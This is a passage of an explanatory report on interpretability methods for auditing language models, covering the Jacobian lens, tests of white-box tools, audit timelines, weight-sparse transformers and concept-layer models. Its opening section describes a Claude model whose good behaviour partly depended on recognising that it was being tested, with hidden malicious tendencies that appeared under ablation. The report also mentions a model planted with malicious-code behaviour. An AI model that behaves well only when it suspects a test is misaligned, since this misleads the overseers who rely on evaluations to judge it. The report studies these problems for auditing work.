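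The clearest published result of such a test comes from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They used a new method of reading activations and found the words "fake" and "fictional" inside a Claude model during alignment tests, though the model had not always said it suspected anything. When they ablated the directions for these words, the model sometimes showed previously hidden malicious tendencies. Its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising the test, so its score overstated how well it would behave elsewhere.

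Behavioural tests alone could not have shown this, which is a strong argument for including white-box tools in audits. An auditor repeating the experiment should also ablate unrelated words by the same amount, because any large change to the activations can make a model erratic. The problem is still growing. Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Help Net Security reports that Anthropic therefore considers its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

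### How the Jacobian lens reads an activation

The new method, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), turns an activation into a ranked list of words, as the logit lens does. The logit lens works badly in earlier layers because the network stores the same information in different directions there than in the final layer. The J-lens accounts for this by first estimating what the remaining layers would do to the activation.

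To make this estimate, the researchers measure how a tiny change to the activation at layer ℓ would change the final activation, both at the same position in the text and at every later one. The result is a table of rates of change called a Jacobian matrix. They average it over many positions in a thousand prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

W_U holds one direction for each word, norm rescales the activation, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

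In the earlier logit lens example, the direction for "smile" was (1, 0) and the direction for "face" was (0.5, 1). Suppose a middle layer stores "smile" along the second neuron instead, and the later layers on average swap the two neurons' values. For the activation (0, 4), the logit lens gives "smile" a score of 0 and "face" a score of 4. The J-lens first converts the activation to (4, 0), then gives "smile" a score of 4 and "face" a score of 2.

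Averaging over prompts removes effects that are specific to one prompt. For example, strengthening the representation of France makes "Paris" more likely in a question about the capital of France, but it would not do so in most other texts. The average therefore mainly keeps the words that an activation tends to make more likely in general.

In one test, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. The model wrote only the sentence. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" at earlier layers, then "nine" and then "seven" at later ones. The lens gives mostly noise in the first third of the network, and in the last few layers it shows little except the next word.

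### What the J-space contains and what it leaves out

Every word in the model's vocabulary has a J-lens direction. There are more words than neurons in a layer, so adding enough of these directions together could produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that a few directions, usually no more than 25, can produce when added together with positive strengths. The J-space resembles an SAE dictionary in which every feature already has a label, because each direction comes with the word it promotes.

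The researchers tested the directions by asking Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before the model answered, "Soccer" was high on the lens's list. The researchers swapped the strengths of "Soccer" and "Rugby" and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model then answered that it had been thinking of rugby.

Some success was guaranteed, because the researchers had chosen the directions for their effect on the model's words. For a harder test, they used the model's own representation of each concept, which they obtained by recording the activation just before the model answered a prompt such as "Tell me about rugby" and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They split this representation into the part that the J-space could express and the remainder, repeated the swap with each part at the same overall strength, and counted how often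 the new item was among the model's five most likely answers.

| What the researchers swapped | Share of the concept's variance | New item in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions | Not applicable | 88% |
| Part of the concept inside the J-space | 6–7% | 59% |
| Part of the concept outside it | About 93% | 5% |

When the researchers also held the relevant J-space readings at their normal values, the 5 per cent fell to zero. The larger part of the representation could therefore affect the model's report only by changing the J-space first.

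The contents of the J-space also affect behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "ethical" and "honest" appeared in the J-space. Ablating these words removed most of the improvement.

But the model also uses a great deal of information that never enters the J-space. In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When asked what came next, it gave an adjective, although the lens never showed "adjective" in the passage. When it was asked which part of speech came next, the word appeared at three positions in the same passage. The model must have represented the grammar in both cases, but the lens showed it only when the model had to name the part of speech. With the J-space suppressed,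 the model could still write fluently, but it struggled with more complex reasoning.

The lens is therefore better suited to finding deliberate plans than habits. It might detect deception in the J-space when a model works out how to deceive users, but it might show nothing if the model has learned to slant its answers automatically. Gurnee and colleagues did find "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code, but planted behaviours may leave clearer traces than ones that arise naturally. The basic lens also covers only concepts that fit in a single token, though the paper describes extensions for longer ones.

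The term "global workspace" in the paper's title comes from a theory of consciousness in which the brain makes a small amount of information widely available for speech and reasoning. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, describe several close parallels between the J-space and this theory, discuss the limits of those parallels, and propose further tests. Both neuroscientists helped develop the theory, and the Anthropic team revised its work before publication partly in response to their questions. The lens's value in an audit depends on the causal experiments, whether or not the comparison with the brain holds.

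### Testing tools on behaviour that nobody planted

An auditor can find the causes of some natural behaviours by changing the prompt and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Would This Change Your Answer?* to get known answers for testing three white-box tools. Their automated system, CHIVE, collects 30 replies to each prompt. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, picks out surprising replies and tries 10 to 15 edits to the prompt to find the cause. A separate judge then checks how well these experiments support the model's explanation.

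In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). It gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. The input names caused this kind of mistake, which appeared in 26 of 30 replies with the original names and in 1 of 30 after CHIVE renamed the inputs "a" and "b" without changing the calculation.

The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurred. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and false if by at most 15. The false claims were plausible, since they came from ideas that the investigating model had selected for testing. After removing vague, unreliable or confused cases, the researchers had 1,294 claims about Gemma.

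Another language model then estimated the probability that each claim was true. It was always given the conversation, and in some versions it could also send up to five requests to a white-box tool. The tools were SAEs, activation oracles and a natural-language autoencoder, which is a network trained to describe an activation in ordinary sentences. Scores run from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking.

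| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any model's predictions, and two tools made Gemini's substantially worse. The tools did no better on a second target, Qwen3-8B, or when Opus could make more requests. Claude Fable 5 spent a night adjusting the instructions and settings for each tool without finding a version that helped. All four researchers had worked on activation oracles, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

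The tools did change individual predictions. In one case, Gemma had wrongly explained a fragment of code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation, and Opus had to predict whether it would give the same explanation without the surrounding program. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned the trick at every point in the explanation and never the surrounding program, so Opus correctly concluded that Gemma had memorised the association. In another case, Gemma chose a Twitch channel called "xqc" that the user had not mentioned, copying the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, which led Opus to the wrong explanation.

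With the autoencoder, Opus more often predicted that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74 to 81 per cent on edits that had little or no effect but fell from 73 to 63 per cent on edits that changed the behaviour, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

Karvonen and colleagues found that the tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. Only 3 of 479 true claims had any autoencoder description that included this causal link. The researchers suggest that this explains why the same kinds of tool did better in blind audits, including some in AuditBench. A planted behaviour can put an out-of-place concept into the activations, so finding an odd word may be enough. The cause of a natural behaviour is often already visible in the prompt, but it is hard to recognise that it matters.

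The test used Gemma and Qwen, which are much smaller than the models companies audit before release, and it included only behaviours that a clear change to the prompt could explain. The researchers also did not let the tools intervene on activations, since that would have come close to running the experiment whose result the tools were supposed to predict. The results are therefore not evidence against ablation or the suppression of test awareness. The study also did not include the J-lens or attribution graphs.

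White-box tools could still help by suggesting explanations that nobody had considered. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which the autoencoder had done this for Claude models. In one, a model ignored a calculator's wrong result without saying so and gave the right answer. The autoencoder's output suggested that the model had already solved the problem while reading it. The researchers described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five possible explanations. For every case, the published cause was among the first three explanations in at least 6 of 10 attempts. Four cases are few, and someone who knows the cause may describe the behaviour in a way that hints at it. Even so, an auditor should ask a language model for explanations before crediting a tool with a discovery.

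This study's experiments cost about $1.90 per investigation in fees for Opus, or $3,300 for a full run on 4,714 prompts. A developer could easily afford that for every release. But changing the prompt can't settle whether a model's unspoken awareness of a test caused a behaviour, which is the kind of question Anthropic uses white-box tools for in its system cards. Karvonen and colleagues note that the cards mostly hedge such findings and that nobody knows how much to rely on them.

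### Time available and time needed

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that the top-scoring model kept its position for a median of about seven weeks between February 2024 and June 2026. Anthropic releases models more often. Between late May and 9 November 2026, it released at least eight models or upgrades, or one about every three and a half weeks. It published its cards for Opus 4.8 on 28 May, Sonnet 5 on 30 June and Opus 5 on 24 July, and published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* on 9 November.

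These intervals don't show how long an audit takes, because an audit can start before a model is finished and several can run at once. Developers seldom state how long their audits take. The closest published number comes from a 30 November post by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic will wait at least two weeks after training a model before using it to help train the next one, according to *Anthropic hoãn ra mắt mô hình AI mới*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô. Amodei also announced that the company was delaying a new model to improve its safeguards.

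One person works about 80 hours in two weeks and about 280 in seven. In the UK government's game with innocent models, a team spent 48 hours on each model and did no better than chance. Checking 3,000 attribution graphs by hand, enough to rule out exceptions more common than 1 in 1,000 for one kind of behaviour, would take 11 to 21 people seven weeks. Automated monitoring of transcripts fits a release schedule much more easily, which may be one reason Anthropic could use it for Opus 4.7 so soon after Mythos Preview.

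An audit that starts before training ends may examine a model that differs from the released one. Anthropic trained the Mythos Preview SAE on a snapshot from partway through the later stages of training, so the SAE's labels may not all fit the finished model. Outside testers face a similar problem. METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz quotes a statement that this version was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released.

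### What outsiders can check

The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design all tested that model before its release. But outsiders rarely have the weights of a commercial model, and they can't repeat a white-box analysis without the weights or special access to activations. They can try the method on open models. *JLence*, a public code repository, contains a version of the J-lens rebuilt from its description and run on a laptop with Qwen and Gemma models of up to 9 billion weights. Such work can show that the lens behaves as described, but not what it would find in Claude.

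Outsiders also see only what the developer publishes. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic did not name the organisations that its models' actions had affected, and gave less detail than usual, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It also redacted its August risk report. There are good reasons for such omissions, but readers can't tell whether anything else is missing. A few striking cases in a system card don't show how many analyses found nothing, or how many interesting features turned out to be mislabelled.

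*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises the further concern that the models evaluating Claude in Anthropic's audits may agree because they share blind spots, since many of them belong to the same family. The critique argues that some of the card's conclusions are stated more confidently than the methods justify, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

Shared blind spots would also weaken Anthropic's overall argument. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, claims that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely". The report gives four supporting reasons, including Anthropic's experience with earlier models and the results of its alignment assessment, but claims no more than "unlikely" for any one of them. Combining weaker evidence this way is legitimate if the methods tend to miss different problems. Two methods that each miss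 one problem in five will both miss only one in 25 if their failures are independent, but one in five if they fail on the same problems. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which could affect several methods at once. METR later questioned the report's methodology but agreed that the risk was low, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

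Nobody can count the problems these audits missed, but later events sometimes reveal one. In June, Anthropic (2026) rated the alignment risk of Mythos 5 as "very low". By September, it had raised the rating to "low" for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after seeing how its models behaved in incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, which it had begun to disclose in July.

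## Training experiments on what transparent design costs

Auditors of released models have to recover concepts from networks that developers trained only to perform well. Developers can instead make the network transparent by design. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for this approach for models that inform high-stakes decisions. She also disputed the common belief that interpretable models must be less accurate than opaque ones.

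That belief does have some basis when the input is language. One of the oldest transparent designs is the generalised additive model, which gives each input its own function and adds up the results:

F(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

A person can plot each function and see exactly what each input contributes. But if such a model rates film reviews by the words they contain, it has to score "good" higher than "bad". The word "not" adds the same amount to both, so "not good" wrongly scores higher than "not bad". Adding a function for every pair of words would fix this, but a vocabulary of 10,000 words has about 50 million pairs, far too many for anyone to read.

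In their survey of transparent designs, *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) write that early designs lacked the expressive power for complex language tasks but that newer ones can stay competitive. How much performance a design loses depends on how much of the network it makes readable. Some recent experiments constrain every weight, while others constrain only the last step before the output.

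### A network with most of its weights set to zero

In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. To simplify the circuits in small language models, they trained the models on Python code and forced nearly all of the weights to be zero, which removed most of the possible connections. In an ordinary model with 2,048 values in its residual stream, each neuron takes input from all 2,048. If only one weight in 500 is non-zero, each neuron takes input from about four. Spreading a concept over many neurons then uses up scarce connections, so training favours compact representations.

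Each training step begins with an ordinary update to all the weights. The program then keeps the largest weights in each matrix, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero. Suppose a matrix has four weights and may keep two:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.50 | −0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| After the update | 0.51 | −0.04 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| After zeroing | 0.51 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

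Weight 3 has replaced weight 2, which shows that the network can still change its connections as it learns. The share of non-zero weights falls gradually over the first half of training and reaches about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The researchers also allow only about a quarter of the activations at each point to be non-zero.

To measure how readable the models were, the team wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. The model had to decide, for example, whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark, whether a variable held a set or a string, or whether a program opened a file for reading or writing. The team then used an automatic search to find the smallest circuit that could do each task with an average loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent. They held everything outside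 the circuit at its average value.

The team compared a sparse model with a dense one, in which almost all weights are non-zero. The two models predicted code about equally well, but the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller. When the team removed only the circuit from the full sparse model, the model performed far worse on the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

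### How the model closes a quotation mark

The simplest published circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges and does its task almost perfectly. A node here is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes.

The model reads an opening bracket and quotation mark as one token, either (" or ('. Two neurons in the first layer respond to it. One is positive for both tokens, so it detects that a string has begun. The other is positive for the token with a double quotation mark and negative for the one with a single quotation mark, so its sign shows which type of quotation mark opened the string.

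Several layers later, an attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The head multiplies each earlier token's detector value, which serves as its key, by a query from the current position. It then converts the results into shares of attention and uses them to average the tokens' type values. Here is the calculation for the unfinished code print("hello, with invented values and a query of 1:

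| | print | (" | hello |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector (key) | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Share of attention | 0.7% | 98.7% | 0.7% |
| Type (value) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The head's output is 0.987 × 1, or about 0.99, which raises the score of the double closing mark. If the opening mark were single, the attention would be the same but the type would be −1. The output would then be about −0.99, and the model would predict the single closing mark.

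A trained researcher can read an attribution graph in an hour or two, while the OpenAI team spent roughly a day on each of the three circuits it interpreted by hand. But each circuit analysis explains a whole class of inputs instead of one prompt, and it includes the attention patterns that attribution graphs leave out. The team chose these circuits because they looked simple, so a typical circuit would probably take longer.

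The bracket circuit is the best evidence that the researchers understood what they had found, because it let them predict the model's mistakes. The model has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested inside another. To decide, it averages the output of an open-bracket detector over all the preceding tokens. If two of ten tokens are open brackets, the average is 0.2, and if one is, the average is 0.1. A later head uses a threshold, say 0.15, to tell the cases apart.

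This method should fail on a long nested list, because two open brackets among 20 tokens also average 0.1. It should also fail if a comment before a flat list contains unmatched open brackets, which raise the average. The full model made both mistakes. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, a weakness that the explanation of the sparse model had revealed.

The quotation circuit still describes only part of what its components do. Its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Only some of its nodes have the same meaning throughout the training data. The bracket circuit is much more entangled. Its six channels have 283 edges, and parts that the researchers left out of their simplified account have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues think it would be hard to trace this circuit without already having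 examples of the task, which an auditor looking for an unknown behaviour would not have.

The circuits also fall short of a stricter test of faithfulness, which requires that an irrelevant node can be set to any value it takes on other inputs, not just fixed at its average, without doing harm. In early experiments, the team found this much harder to satisfy than the requirement for the average alone. Some nodes also carry information in how strongly they are active, so describing only when they are active leaves part of their role unexplained.

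### What single weights do

If a sparse network were fully readable, an auditor could pick any weight and find out what it was for, without choosing a task first. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested how often this is possible. Their system removes one weight and finds the tokens where the model's predictions change most. A language model then writes up to 100 short programs, each meant to identify those tokens from the surrounding text.

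A good program should select the tokens where the weight matters and no others. Suppose removing a weight raises the model's loss from 2.000 to 2.010. Restoring it only on the tokens the program selects lowers the loss to 2.001, which recovers 0.009 of the 0.010 increase, or 90 per cent. Restoring it only on the other tokens lowers the loss to 2.009, which recovers 10 per cent. The program's score is the smaller of 0.90 and 1 − 0.10. Both equal 0.90 here, so the score is 0.90. A weight counts as interpretable if its best program scores at least 0.75 and selects no more than half of all tokens.

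The researchers applied this to OpenAI's sparse model, to a sparse and a dense model that Drori had trained on simple stories, and to a small dense model from the Pythia family. These are the shares of sampled non-zero weights that passed:

| Model | On the text used to write the program | On new text | Reliably, across ten more samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
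| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, since the sparse story model's rate on the strictest test is more than six times the dense model's. The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31 per cent for sparse models, but the strictest test supports only 9.6 to 15. The share is higher among the weights with the largest effects, about a quarter of which passed. Even so, most non-zero weights in the most readable language models available have no short description that works reliably. The programs also identify only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

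### Why sparse models have stayed small

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Much of the difference comes from the hardware. An H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations a second when it multiplies solid blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on other work. Non-zero weights scattered through a matrix don't form solid blocks, so the fast units mostly multiply zeros.

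To decide which weights to keep during training, the program must calculate an update for every weight, including those currently at zero. Training a model with one non-zero weight in 1,000 therefore takes more than a thousandth of the work of training a dense one. The team thinks the software could be improved considerably, and many neurons are currently wasted because they stop activating. But it argues that even on a chip built for them, sparse models could not match the efficiency of dense ones, because connecting every part of memory to every arithmetic unit takes extra space on the chip.

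The experiments also show a trade-off between ability and readability. For a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights constant improves both. That partly supports Rudin's side of the argument, because the trade-off can be reduced, though only by using a larger model. The team has not managed to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the models readable, and it considers sparse models unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

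### Bridges to an ordinary model

For these reasons, the OpenAI team also tried training a sparse model as a readable copy of an existing dense one. The two models have the same number of layers, and small translators called bridges connect them before each attention and MLP step. If dᵢ and sᵢ are the dense and sparse activations at point i, one bridge converts dᵢ into an estimate of sᵢ, and another converts sᵢ back. Part of the training penalty is

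Σ [error(fᵢ(dᵢ), sᵢ) + error(gᵢ(sᵢ), dᵢ)]

where fᵢ and gᵢ are the two translators. The rest of the penalty comes from hybrid runs, in which the computation starts in one model, crosses a bridge and finishes in the other. These runs should give the same predictions as the dense model alone.

The researchers tested the bridges by changing one value in the sparse copy and translating the change to the dense model. In one test, the text contained a double-quoted string, and they set the copy's quotation-type channel to its value for a single-quoted string. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. In another test, they changed a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon, and the dense model's probability of writing a colon rose less steeply.

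Both tests used four-layer models, and Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. The bridges compare the models only between steps, so the copy could match the original at every bridge and still carry out a step differently. More tests on changes that the training did not cover would make this less likely. For large models, the team suggests copying only a narrow range of behaviour, such as refusal or deception, which would take less computing than copying everything.

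### Routing predictions through labelled concepts

A concept bottleneck constrains what reaches a network's output but leaves most of the network unconstrained. In the original design, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, a network first predicts a set of human concepts and then answers using only those. A network that identifies birds might estimate wing colour and beak shape, then choose a species from these estimates. If the right answer depends on something missing from the list, such as leg length, the network cannot use it. Gao, Meng and colleagues attribute the often lower accuracy of such models to this loss of information. Hybrid designs add another channel for whatever the concepts leave out, which recovers accuracy but also lets the network bypass the concepts.

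Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs, applies the hybrid design on a much larger scale. To build a list of concepts, Madsen and colleagues had a language model tag 44 million short passages, grouped the 14 million distinct tags by meaning, and merged the groups into about 33,700 concepts. A smaller model then labelled about 11 billion passages, or 1.5 trillion tokens.

In a blind test, people rated how well each concept's name fitted the words most associated with it. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. Applying the names to passages was less reliable. A language model rated their relevance to new text at 2.94 out of 5 on average. The list also reflects the training data more than an auditor's needs. Science accounts for 38 per cent of the concepts, while the separate set of labels about alignment has only eight entries.

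The concept layer sits between the main network and the final step that scores each word. It splits the last activation h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a sum of labelled concept directions, each multiplied by a strength between 0 and 1. The second part, u, is a similar sum over about 100,000 unlabelled concepts that the model develops during training, and ε is the remainder.

The final step is linear, so each part contributes separately to a word's score. Suppose the word "goal" has a score of 6. If a football concept has strength 0.9 and the dot product of its direction with the word's direction is 4, it contributes 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. Other labelled concepts contribute 0.4, unlabelled concepts 1.2 and the remainder 0.8. Setting the football strength to zero while keeping everything else the same lowers the score by exactly 3.6.

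The parts add up exactly because ε is defined as whatever is left over, so they would add up even if the concept directions were random. The explanation is useful only if the labelled concepts account for most of the score and their labels are right. Training encourages this by rewarding correct concept predictions and by randomly removing ε, so that the model can't depend on it too heavily.

Steerling also learns to predict text by filling in hidden tokens, so an auditor can hide a word in the input and see how the output changes without giving the model a kind of input that was absent from its training.

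### How much of the output the concepts cover

Madsen and colleagues measure coverage as the share of a word's score that passes through concepts:

coverage = (|K| + |U|) / (|K| + |U| + |E|)

where K, U and E are the contributions from labelled concepts, unlabelled concepts and the remainder. In the "goal" example, K is 4.0, U is 1.2 and E is 0.8, so coverage is 87 per cent. The labelled concepts alone account for only 67 per cent.

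Steerling's average coverage was 87.6 per cent. This counts both labelled and unlabelled concepts, so it is an upper limit on the share that a person could read from labels. It can also understate the remainder's importance when contributions cancel out. If labelled concepts add 10 to a score, unlabelled ones subtract 9 and the remainder adds 1, coverage is 95 per cent, but the remainder accounts for half of the final score of 2.

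Removing the remainder would make coverage 100 per cent by definition, but when the researchers tried this in a smaller model, its abilities suffered enough that they kept the remainder. Steerling therefore still trades some accuracy for interpretability, although the remainder makes this trade-off much milder than in a strict bottleneck.

Even full coverage with perfect labels would explain only the last step. The main network, which decides how strongly each concept is active, would still be as opaque as any other. On the earlier question about Dallas, for example, the layer might show that concepts for Texas and state capitals contributed to the answer "Austin", but not whether the network worked out the state first. Madsen and colleagues don't claim to explain the whole network, and guarantee only particular kinds of explanation.

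### Information hidden in a labelled concept

The earlier example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender is a case of concept leakage. In Steerling, each concept has one fixed direction, but its strength can take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves room for extra information. The strength of "sports" might be 0.9 in texts about men and 0.8 in texts about women. Both values correctly indicate sport, but the final step can use the difference to choose between "he" and "she". Training can produce leakage without anyone intending it, because the extra information helps predict the next word.

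Steerling's main safeguard against leakage is to replace the model's predicted strengths with the correct labels during training. A label is either present or absent, so it can't carry the difference between a strength of 0.8 and one of 0.9. At first the final step always received the correct labels, but the model has to work without them once people use it. The researchers therefore reduced the share of cases with correct labels to about half during the main training run and lowered it further afterwards. Leakage is possible again whenever the model uses its own predictions.

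The training also penalises overlap between labelled and unlabelled concepts. This keeps the two groups more distinct, but it doesn't directly test whether the "sports" concept also encodes gender. The penalty detects only linear overlap, and the overlap rose sharply in the last third of the main run.

An auditor could test for leakage by collecting passages with identical correct labels and training a probe to predict gender from the concept strengths alone. If the probe succeeded, the strengths would contain information that the labels omit. The auditor could then test whether the model used that information by replacing the strengths with the correct labels and checking whether the choice of pronoun changed.

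### What the concept layer costs

The layer makes up about 89 per cent of a model with 10 million weights, because the concept list does not shrink with the network. It makes up 4 per cent of Steerling, and Madsen and colleagues project less than 1 per cent for the largest commercial models. Labelling the data takes about 2 per cent as much computing as training Steerling. Running a model of 0.6 billion weights over 1.5 trillion tokens requires about 2 × 0.6 billion × 1.5 trillion, or 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, while the researchers report 7.6 × 10²² for training Steerling.

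To measure the effect on ability, they trained small models with and without the layer over a thousandfold range of computing budgets. They tested both ordinary models, which write from left to right, and models like Steerling, which fill in hidden tokens. They conclude that the layer adds a small offset for each type of model, which stays the same as scale increases.

The evidence is consistent with a concept layer making text prediction slightly worse, but it isn't precise enough to establish that the loss rises by a fixed amount. Each type of model was trained at only four computing budgets. For left-to-right models, the fitted curve levels off at a loss of 1.19 with the layer and 1.86 without it, with overlapping margins of error. The researchers attribute the steep improvement with the layer to the oversized concept list, which makes the smallest models unusually weak. This is more plausible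 than a concept layer eventually making a model better at predicting text. When they extended the fit for Steerling's design to its full size, it predicted a loss of 2.61, but the actual loss was somewhat worse, at 2.72.

On standard benchmarks, Steerling's average was within about 10 per cent of the averages of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing. Guide Labs, which developed Steerling, reported all of these results itself. The comparison suggests that the layer doesn't severely harm performance, but it can't isolate the layer's effect, because the models also differ in their training data and the amount of computing used. A better control would be a second Steerling trained on the same data without the layer.

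The training run also showed the practical risks of a new design. It used 320 A100 chips for about 21 days, or 161,000 chip-hours. The researchers later traced several problems to their own choices, including hiding too many tokens late in the run and using data with too little mathematics and code. Hiding too many tokens contributed to a fall of about a quarter in the model's score on a general knowledge test.

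The layer's intended controls were also unreliable at this stage, which shows that a design can make a concept easy to find without making it easy to control. The researchers tried to steer the model towards 72 random concepts by adding each concept's direction to its activations. The resulting text expressed the concept more strongly than text produced by a written instruction (1.07 against 0.91 out of 2), but its quality was much lower (0.97 against 1.59). About a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers steered towards them. Training had not included this kind of change, so the researchers added it in a second stage of 150 billion tokens.

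### Three routes for an existing system

A company with an opaque model could add a concept layer and fine-tune the model, train a readable copy, or start again from scratch.

Fine-tuning probably requires the least computing of any way to change the model itself. Madsen and colleagues say their approach also works for fine-tuning, but with weaker guarantees, because the training has to reorganise representations that already exist. The survey by Gao, Meng and colleagues describes B-cos language models, another design that people have added to trained models by fine-tuning to make explanations more faithful. Steerling's second stage gives a rough idea of how much computing is needed. Training computing is commonly estimated as 6 × weights × tokens, so 8 billion weights and 150 billion tokens require about 7 × 10²¹ operations. At the speed of the main run, this would take two or three days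 on the same chips.

The company could save more by keeping the original network frozen and training only the concept layer. If the layer keeps its remainder, the three parts still add up to the original activation, so the model's outputs don't change. But the concepts would then be little more than a large set of probes, and as with other probes, it would be unclear whether the network uses what they detect.

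A readable copy needs no concept labels and leaves the original model unchanged. The cost of building one depends on how much behaviour it has to reproduce. Nobody has tested the method on a model of commercial size. The copy would also be expensive to run, so a company would presumably use it for audits and keep the original for customers.

Retraining from scratch gives the designer the most control, and the two designs differ enormously in cost. By the same rule, training 8 billion weights on 1.2 trillion tokens takes

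6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 1.2 × 10¹² ≈ 5.8 × 10²² operations.

This roughly matches the figure for Steerling, which is higher because it covers 150 billion more tokens and includes attention and the concept layer. Multiplying by 100 to 1,000 gives 5.8 × 10²⁴ to 5.8 × 10²⁵ operations for a weight-sparse model of the same ability. The multiplier comes from far smaller models, so it may not hold at this size.

| Route | Data | Computing | Time on Steerling's 320 chips |
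|---|---|---|---|
| Add a concept layer and fine-tune | 150 billion labelled tokens (assumed) | About 7 × 10²¹ | 2–3 days |
| Train a sparse copy | Unlabelled text and the original's activations | 100–1,000 times that of a dense model as capable as the copy | Untested at this size |
| Retrain with a concept layer | 1.2 trillion labelled tokens | About 5.8 × 10²² | 21 days |
| Retrain with sparse weights | 1.2 trillion unlabelled tokens | 5.8 × 10²⁴ to 5.8 × 10²⁵ | 6–58 years |

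At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, Steerling's main run would cost about $320,000, and the sparse version $32 million to $320 million. The sparse model would also cost far more per use. By comparison, Google's first set of open dictionaries took about 15 per cent of the computing used to train one of the models it describes. A concept layer is therefore cheap enough for a company to consider for its next model, but full weight sparsity is currently realistic only for small research models.

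The amount of retesting also differs. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the company would have to check the model's abilities and safety behaviour again, then measure coverage, leakage and label accuracy. Retraining produces a new model, so the company could not assume that any of the old results hold, and it would also have to repeat the training that turns the model into an assistant. With a readable copy, earlier tests of the original remain valid, but the auditor must show that the two models respond alike to new inputs and to changes in their activations. Each update to the original would require at least a check that the copy still matches, and possibly further training.

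## What researchers expect and where they disagree

Chris Olah, who helped found mechanistic interpretability and later Anthropic, conjectured that neural networks become harder to interpret as they grow more capable, then easier, and then possibly harder again. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described the idea in the 2019 post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. In the comments, Olah called the post a "pretty accurate description" of his views.

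The simplest models, such as linear regression, are easy to read because each input has one coefficient. Larger models are harder to read. Olah thinks this is because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and rely on confused versions, while more capable models can represent the full concepts. For example, he found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the older, weaker AlexNet. He expected models to keep getting easier to interpret until they reached roughly human level, after which their concepts would still be crisp but increasingly alien.

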